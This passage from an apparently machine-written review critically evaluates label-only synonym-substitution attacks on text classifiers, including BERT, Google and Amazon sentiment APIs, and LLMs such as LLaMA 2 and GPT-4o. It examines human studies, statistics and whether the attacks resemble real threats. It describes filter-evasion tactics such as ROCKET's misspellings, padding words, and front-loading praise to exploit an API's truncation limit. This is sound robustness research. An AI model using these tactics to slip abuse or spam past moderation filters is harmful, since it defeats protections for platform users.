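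On MR, all four attacks did much worse in the later test. Each cell gives the share of words changed in the paper's automatic tests, then the share of labels that the volunteers kept. The first column is based on the assumption that Liu and colleagues used their main budget of 1,000 queries for the human check.

| Attack | HQA-Attack paper | LBA paper, 100 queries |
|---|---|---|
| HLBB | 14.5%, 82.6% | 27.2%, 62.8% |
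| TextHoaxer | 11.9%, 84.8% | 16.9%, 66.0% |
| LeapAttack | 14.6%, 84.0% | 17.0%, 67.5% |
| HQA-Attack | 11.1%, 87.4% | 16.2%, 65.2% |

In the second test, HLBB changed about two and a half more words per review and LeapAttack only about half a word more, yet their scores fell by similar amounts, 19.8 and 16.5 points. The number of changed words therefore can't explain most of the drop. The second team may have used harder reviews, poorer synonyms or stricter volunteers.

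Neither team reports how often its volunteers labeled the original reviews correctly, a baseline that would have helped to separate these causes. MR consists of short extracts, some of them ambiguous, so readers would mislabel some even without an attack. If the second group of volunteers had scored 80% on the originals, the attacks would look much less destructive than if they had scored 98%.

Two-label tasks also flatter an attack, because a reader who can't tell what a review means still has an even chance of guessing correctly. If readers recognise the opinion in a share $r$ of the texts and guess on the rest, their accuracy is

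$$a = r + \frac{1 - r}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = 2a - 1.$$

If readers guess at random between the two labels whenever they can't tell a review's opinion, 96% accuracy means that they understood the opinion in 92% of the reviews, but 64.4% accuracy means that they understood it in only 29%. These estimates would be wrong if many altered reviews clearly expressed the opposite opinion, because readers would then give the wrong label without guessing.

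Small samples are a further difficulty. If the ten volunteers always agreed with one another, the standard error of an 84.4% score on 50 reviews would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.844 \times 0.156}{50}} \approx 5.1 \text{ percentage points}.$$

If their errors were independent, it would be 1.6 points. The fall from 84.4% to 64.4% is unlikely to be due to chance, even in the first case. Chance is harder to rule out for the newest attack's lead over the next best, which was between 2.0 and 3.2 points in these tests. The ranking also differed between teams. HQA-Attack came first of four on MR when its own developers ran the test and fourth of five when Guo and colleagues did.

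Maheshwary and colleagues asked evaluators to label HLBB's altered texts and to rate their grammar and their similarity to the originals. On a scale from 1 to 5, grammar scored 4.44 on IMDB and 4.13 on SNLI. Similarity, rated 0, 0.5 or 1, averaged 0.93 on IMDB and 0.90 on SNLI. The evaluators gave 92% of the altered SNLI texts their original label. HLBB had changed 16.7% of the words in those hypotheses, so this is a better result than the later tests on MR would suggest.

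### GPT-4o as a judge

Guo and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to label texts that the attacks had altered to fool BERT, using the smallest query budget for each dataset. Unlike the human tests, this one has a baseline. The table gives the percentage of texts to which GPT-4o assigned the true label.

| Dataset | Unaltered | HLBB | TextHoaxer | LeapAttack | HQA-Attack | LBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
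| MR | 91.5 | 60.6 | 66.1 | 65.5 | 62.4 | 66.2 |
| AG News | 89.4 | 79.0 | 82.1 | 75.5 | 73.2 | 87.4 |
| Yelp | 98.4 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 92.0 | 92.6 | 94.7 |
| IMDB | 93.3 | 61.0 | 88.8 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 91.9 |

On MR, the four older attacks scored 61% to 66%, compared with 91.5% for unaltered reviews. LBA did no better than TextHoaxer, although its USE similarity was 0.054 higher and it changed a third fewer words. The random start had fooled BERT on 90.7% of the reviews, so if GPT-4o's labels are right, LBA's valid success rate was about 60% (90.7% × 66.2%).

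The altered texts kept their labels much more often on Yelp, probably because a long review repeats its opinion in several places. On AG News, HLBB had the lowest similarity of the five attacks but preserved more labels than LeapAttack or HQA-Attack. An attack with a higher similarity score therefore does not necessarily preserve labels better, even when one team calculates all the scores.

The paper takes a changed label from GPT-4o as a sign that the text has lost its meaning, which is debatable. In another part of the paper, where a GPT-4o model is one of the targets, a changed label counts as a successful attack. Both interpretations can't be right for the same kind of error, and GPT-4o may have mislabelled some altered reviews that a person would still understand.

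The human results lessen that worry. On MR, with a somewhat larger budget of 100 queries, volunteers gave 62.8% to 70.4% of the altered texts their original label, which is close to GPT-4o's range. The volunteers' and GPT-4o's labels also show the same odd result on IMDB, where HLBB did far worse than every other attack. Similarity doesn't easily explain GPT-4o's labels there. LeapAttack's texts had a USE score only 0.019 higher than HLBB's, but 88.9% of them kept their label, compared with 61.0% of HLBB's.

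GPT-4o also judged whether it could fully understand each text. For LBA, the best of the five attacks, it rated 38% of the texts fully understandable on MR, 16% on AG News, 32% on Yelp and 68% on IMDB. GPT-4o could still name the topic of 87% of the altered AG News stories, so a text can keep its label without being fully understandable. The paper gives no figure for unaltered texts, so some of the difficulty may come from the news extracts themselves.

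### What wider studies found

Four larger studies of synonym attacks reached mostly unfavourable conclusions. They focused on attacks that use confidence scores, or on the replacement words, so their numbers don't apply directly to hard-label attacks, although those attacks use many of the same synonyms.

In *Reevaluating NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020), Morris and colleagues examined TextFooler and the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues. They used surveys to find out how similar two words, or two texts, must be before people agree that they mean the same thing. They found that the altered texts often did not keep the original meaning, and that 45% introduced grammatical errors (the paper's later abstract gives 38%). When they raised the minimum similarity to match their annotators' judgements, the attack success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points.

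The synonym sets help explain that fall. A hard-label attack usually allows 50 synonyms for a word, and most of them would fail a limit as strict as the 0.9 in the tests by Berger and colleagues, although some might still be acceptable in a particular sentence.

In *BERT is Robust!*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) examined four attack methods used against BERT (TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE). They asked people to judge individual word substitutions, then estimated the probability that all the substitutions in a text would be acceptable. They concluded that 96% to 99% of the attacks they analysed did not preserve meaning.

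The result depends on how judgements of single words combine. If readers accepted 60% of substitutions and each judgement were independent, a text with two substitutions would pass 36% of the time, and one with five would pass 8% of the time ($0.6^5$). HLBB changed about five words in an average AG News story even when it ran to completion, so most of its texts would fail a similar standard too.

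This conclusion is compatible with HLBB's human test, in which 96% of the altered reviews kept their label, because the two tests measured different things. A review with one bad synonym fails the test of Hauser and colleagues, but a reader may still easily tell that the reviewer liked the film. If readers still assign the original label, that is enough to show that a classifier makes mistakes, but not that it can't handle synonyms, because it may have failed on words that were never synonyms.

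Hauser and colleagues attribute the attacks' success mainly to poor input. In support, they found that training BERT on similarly altered data prevented many of the attacks, and that adding a step after the model's prediction reduced success rates to below 5%. A defender of the attacks could reply that a model that needs such help was already fragile.

In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2023) tested four common ways of finding replacement words, including taking nearest neighbours among counter-fitted vectors. All four produced a large share of words that were ungrammatical or changed the meaning, and the usual checks on grammar and sentence similarity missed many of these. This is the most direct evidence against the hard-label attacks, since a better search can't help much if few of the available words are suitable and the similarity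 score can't reliably identify them.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 people to find out whether texts altered by several word-based attacks, including TextFooler, kept their original label in readers' eyes and seemed natural. They concluded that the attacks would be impractical wherever people check the text, and that smaller human studies had been too optimistic. The hard-label papers' own human studies are open to the same criticism, since they used 20 or 50 original texts and reported no results for the unaltered versions.

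## Whether the tests resemble real attacks

How closely an altered text must keep its original meaning depends on who is attacking the classifier and why. In papers on hard-label attacks, the attacker is usually an outsider who can query a commercial service but sees only its labels. Liu and colleagues wrote that most real services don't show users confidence scores, and Guo and colleagues repeated this in 2026. But Google's and Amazon's sentiment services, which several of these research teams attacked, do show them.

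### What the services return

Google's client library for its sentiment service already listed a score between −1 (negative) and 1 (positive) before 2021. According to Google Cloud's *Natural Language API Basics*, the service now returns a score for the whole text, a score for each sentence, and a magnitude, which measures how much emotion the text contains. It doesn't return a label, so researchers testing a hard-label attack on it must turn the score into a label themselves and hide the score from the attack.

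The rule for turning a sentiment score into a label can decide whether an attack succeeds. Suppose an attack lowers a review's score from 0.3 to 0.1. Google Cloud advises users to choose their own threshold, and gives 0.25 as an example of where "clearly positive" might begin. With that threshold, the attack changes the label. Google Cloud's *Analyzing Sentiment* uses a simpler rule that counts any score above zero as positive, so the label would stay the same. Liu and colleagues don't give the rule they used.

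Google's score would help a soft-label attacker in much the same way as a probability, although it is not one. The sentence scores would also let the attacker see which sentence to change first. Saxena's TextDecepter had to query each sentence separately and still got less information.

Amazon's service returns a label and confidence scores. In early 2023, the *detect_sentiment* documentation from Amazon Web Services (AWS) listed a score for each of four sentiments: positive, negative, neutral and mixed. AWS's current page, *Sentiment*, lists the same four, and its example gives scores to as many as 18 decimal places. Saxena noted that Microsoft's service also returned scores in 2020. Liu and colleagues attacked Alibaba's service too, but they don't say what it returned.

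Without the classifier's scores, LimeAttack needed about 16 times as many queries on MR as TextFooler, which uses them, for a similar success rate. Google and Amazon provide scores, but neither Liu and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues ran a soft-label attack with them.

The label-only setting fits finished applications better. When a platform blocks a comment, the person who wrote it learns only that it was blocked. But if the platform relies on a commercial service, an attacker may be able to open an account with the same service, use its scores to refine the text, and then post it on the platform.

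Some hard-label attacks are also poorly suited to a live filter, where each query is an attempt to post something and any text that fools the filter is published. HLBB and its successors start with a garbled text that already fools the classifier, so the attacker would publish that text first and then a series of slightly better versions. LimeAttack is better suited to this setting because it stops at its first success.

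### Tests on commercial services

Yu and colleagues attacked Amazon's service with 20 IMDB reviews and allowed 2,000 queries for each. They chose so few because of the cost.

| Attack | Success rate | Words changed | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLBB | 65% | 5.7% | 0.821 |
| TextHoaxer | 65% | 5.2% | 0.822 |
| TextHacker | 75% | 3.1% | 0.809 |

TextHacker succeeded on only two more reviews than TextHoaxer. If the attacks' results differed on only those two reviews, and each was equally likely to favor either attack, chance alone would give one of them a two-review lead half the time. The difference in words changed is easier to believe. TextHacker changed about seven words in an average review and TextHoaxer changed 11, which is almost exactly what the same team found on BERT with many more reviews.

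In its early-2023 documentation, AWS warned that the service analysed only the first 500 characters of a text. An average IMDB review is more than twice that long. If the limit already applied when Yu and colleagues ran their test in 2022, all seven of TextHacker's changes had to fall within roughly the first 90 words to have an effect, and they would make up nearly 8% of the text analysed. An attacker who knew about the limit could have put 500 characters of praise in front of a hostile review instead of substituting synonyms, and the service would have analysed only the praise. The description of the text field in AWS's current *DetectSentiment* reference mentions only a maximum size of five kilobytes.

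Liu and colleagues used 100 MR reviews of at least 20 words, with 350 queries per review. Each table cell gives the similarity and the share of words changed.

| Attack | Google | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|
| TextHoaxer | 0.761, 7.179% | 0.783, 6.190% |
| LeapAttack | 0.732, 10.699% | 0.777, 7.198% |
| HQA-Attack | 0.818, 7.117% | 0.834, 6.183% |

HQA-Attack beats TextHoaxer in similarity by 0.057 on Google and 0.051 on Alibaba, slightly smaller leads than it has on BERT. It also changes fewer words, but the difference is negligible. If the reviews averaged 25 words, the difference across all 100 reviews would be one or two words on Google and less than one word on Alibaba. The results leave out success rates, so it is unclear how many reviews fooled either service.

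Sentiment analysis services seem easy to fool, judging by the PAT paper's small test. But their paying customers have little reason to fool them, and film reviews are an unlikely setting for a security problem.

### Would a real attacker use synonyms?

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), a different team from the one behind OASIS, go further in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* and question the attacks themselves. They consider someone who wants to get an abusive message past a filter while keeping the abuse understandable to readers. No reader will compare the message with an earlier draft, so the changes needn't be few or hard to notice.

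In their example, the synonym attack PWWS turns a rude sentence about a toaster into nonsense about a "wassailer". They suggest that a real attacker would put a space in the middle of the swear word and add "peace peace peace" at the end.

They agree with the hard-label papers that a real attacker sees only decisions, such as pass or reject, but they object to the rest of the design. Existing attacks need hundreds of queries, and many depend on word databases or language models, whereas a real attacker can be anyone with a social media account. They would judge an attack first on whether it fools the filter, keeps the harmful meaning and uses few queries, and only then on whether its changes are small and its grammar is good. They still give quality some weight because spam and fake news work better when they read naturally.

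To illustrate their point, they built a label-only attack called ROCKET. It first adds a few words common in the class the attacker wants, such as legitimate email. Then it picks words in small batches and misspells them by inserting a space or stray character, or by deleting, swapping or replacing letters, until the label changes.

They tested it against BERT on ten datasets covering misinformation, fake reviews, toxic posts, spam and sensitive information. Each of the first three results columns gives the success rate and average number of queries for one dataset. The last column gives human ratings, out of 2, of how well the altered toxic posts kept their harmful meaning.

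| Attack | Toxic tweets | Computer-generated reviews | Spam | Meaning kept, toxic posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 10.4%, 78 | 18.2%, 360 | 0.2%, 962 | 0.87 |
| BERT-Attack | 56.8%, 139 | 94.6%, 401 | 2.2%, 4,336 | 0.35 |
| DeepWordBug, stronger setting | 85.4%, 22 | 68.8%, 75 | 0.0%, 264 | 1.03 |
| ROCKET | 72.4%, 19 | 97.2%, 37 | 1.1%, 60 | 1.98 |

TextFooler and BERT-Attack replace words, while DeepWordBug changes characters. BERT-Attack had the highest success rate on five of the ten datasets and ROCKET on four, but BERT-Attack used far more queries and usually destroyed the meaning of toxic posts. Word substitution is prone to this because the filter reacts to the offensive word, and replacing that word also removes the offence.

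The comparison is less fair than it looks because Chen, Gao and colleagues ran the rival attacks with labels only, although all of them normally use confidence scores. They also left out HLBB and TextHoaxer, two attacks designed to use only labels. A random start would probably have raised the success rates, but it changes so many words that little of the original message might survive.

The spam results may matter more than how the attacks rank against each other. BERT correctly labelled over 99% of the emails in both spam datasets, and no attack succeeded on more than 6.5% of them. A company therefore can't learn much about its spam filter from an attack's success rate on film reviews.

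### The reply from HQA-Attack

Liu and colleagues answer this criticism in an appendix. They accept that it may be reasonable for security but say it doesn't apply to evaluating models, explaining them or producing training data. They write that they aim to measure and improve robustness. A black-box attack imitates the conditions a real attacker would face, which should give a more accurate evaluation. Developers can then train the model on the altered texts.

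The two sides disagree less than the reply suggests. Chen, Gao and colleagues themselves write that well-made synonym attacks are very useful for evaluation, explanation and training. But they also make a point that Liu and colleagues don't answer, which is that people trying to improve their own model can see its parameters, so they have no reason to work from the outputs alone.

The first step of the reply depends on the attack resembling what a real attacker would do, but a real attacker probably wouldn't choose synonyms carefully. The second step does need careful synonyms, but a developer could find them faster with gradients or confidence scores. The HQA-Attack paper also contains no experiment showing that retraining on its texts makes a model more robust. The HLBB team ran such an experiment and found a modest gain.

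A hard-label synonym attack works under two restrictions: it uses only the classifier's output labels, and it tries to make small changes that preserve meaning. The table gives a judgement of which uses call for each restriction.

| Use | Only labels available? | Small, careful changes needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Getting abuse past a filter | usually | no, if readers still understand it |
| Getting spam or fake reviews past a filter | usually | partly, because readers must believe the text |
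| Testing or retraining one's own model | no | yes |
| Auditing someone else's closed classifier | sometimes | yes |

The argument by Chen, Gao and colleagues is convincing for abuse but weaker for fake reviews, where clumsy spelling could expose the writer. The case for HQA-Attack is strongest for outside audits, in which a regulator or researcher who can see only a filter's decisions may want to know whether harmless rewording changes them. Testing the filter with misspelled words wouldn't answer that question. None of the papers from 2021 to 2023 presents such an audit as its main purpose.

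### Older classifiers and language models

The usual target models are old. WordLSTM uses a type of network that dates from 1997, WordCNN dates from 2014 and BERT from 2018. Old targets can still be realistic, since a company that checks millions of posts a day may well prefer a small, cheap classifier. But many people can now get a label by asking a language model for one, which changes the attacker's position in several ways.

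Label-only access is more natural when the classifier is a prompted language model, because the model answers with a word. But anyone can download the weights of models such as LLaMA 2 and Vicuna and calculate confidence scores. The label also depends on the wording of the prompt, and the model may give an answer that isn't on the list of labels, so researchers must decide whether to count such an answer as a successful attack.

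Guo and colleagues attacked both of these models and one from the GPT-4o family, with 50 queries per MR review and 200 per Yelp review. The attacks share a random starting step, and the success rates are for that step. The other columns give the share of words changed by LBA (the team's sampling attack) and by the best of TextHoaxer, LeapAttack and HQA-Attack.

| Target | MR: success | LBA | Best older attack | Yelp: success | LBA | Best older attack |
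|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.7% | 14.0% | 21.6% | 97.1% | 8.2% | 17.2% |
| LLaMA 2 | 89.6% | 14.9% | 21.0% | 63.1% | 12.9% | 27.9% |
| Vicuna | 96.6% | 11.4% | 14.8% | 74.7% | 9.8% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o model | 71.7% | 19.8% | 31.8% | 50.7% | 22.3% | 31.4% |

On short reviews, LLaMA 2 and Vicuna were about as easy to fool as BERT. On Yelp, all three language models were much harder to fool, perhaps because they make better use of the rest of a long review when some words are odd. LBA changed the fewest words every time, but against the GPT-4o model it still changed about 34 words in an average Yelp review, which is too many for a subtle edit.

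The paper names the GPT-4o model as "GPT-4o-mini-tts-2025-03-20", which is a text-to-speech model. That is an unlikely choice for labelling reviews, so the name is probably a mistake, and it is unclear which GPT-4o model the paper used. None of the three models is close to the strongest language models of 2026.

Language models can also give different answers to the same question. Guo and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words, to 0.1 for LLaMA 2 and Vicuna. This is low but not zero. Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 60% and "negative" 40% at the standard temperature of 1. At 0.1, the odds become

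$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{10} \approx 58 \text{ to } 1,$$

so the model still answers "negative" about 1.7% of the time. If an attack sends 50 texts as borderline as this one, the chance of at least one accidental flip is $1 - 0.983^{50}$, or about 58%. Researchers could catch most of these by querying each finished text again, but Guo and colleagues describe no such check.

Fine-tuning a language model for the task can reverse the ranking of attacks. In the OASIS tests, Chen and colleagues attacked Qwen2.5 without and with fine-tuning, under the same strict limits on changes and queries. Each cell gives the success rate without fine-tuning, then with it.

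| Attack | SST-2 | AG News | Yahoo Answers | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LimeAttack | 47.2%, 22.9% | 53.6%, 15.7% | 49.4%, 22.1% | 38.3%, 16.2% |
| VIWHard | 45.4%, 17.7% | 45.4%, 14.6% | 38.5%, 20.7% | 36.1%, 10.4% |
| LeapAttack | 34.6%, 35.4% | 31.6%, 40.1% | 33.6%, 46.7% | 32.2%, 58.8% |
| HQA-Attack | 18.5%, 37.5% | 19.3%, 40.4% | 18.7%, 55.8% | 16.1%, 61.3% |

LimeAttack beats HQA-Attack on every dataset when Qwen2.5 has no training for the task, but loses on every dataset after the model is fine-tuned. The fine-tuned results resemble those for DistilBERT, a far smaller and older model. HQA-Attack leads on both models, with similar success rates on Yahoo Answers (55.8% and 55.6%). For these attacks, task training seems to matter more than the model's age.

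The results on the untrained version are harder to explain. LimeAttack succeeded on over half of the AG News stories by changing 3.4% of the words, or one or two per story, so the model's labels must often have been easy to change. That should have helped HQA-Attack too, because its random start would change such a label after a few swaps and leave few words to restore. Some of the reversal may come from the texts rather than the model, because Chen and colleagues attack only the texts a model labels correctly, and these differ between the two versions.
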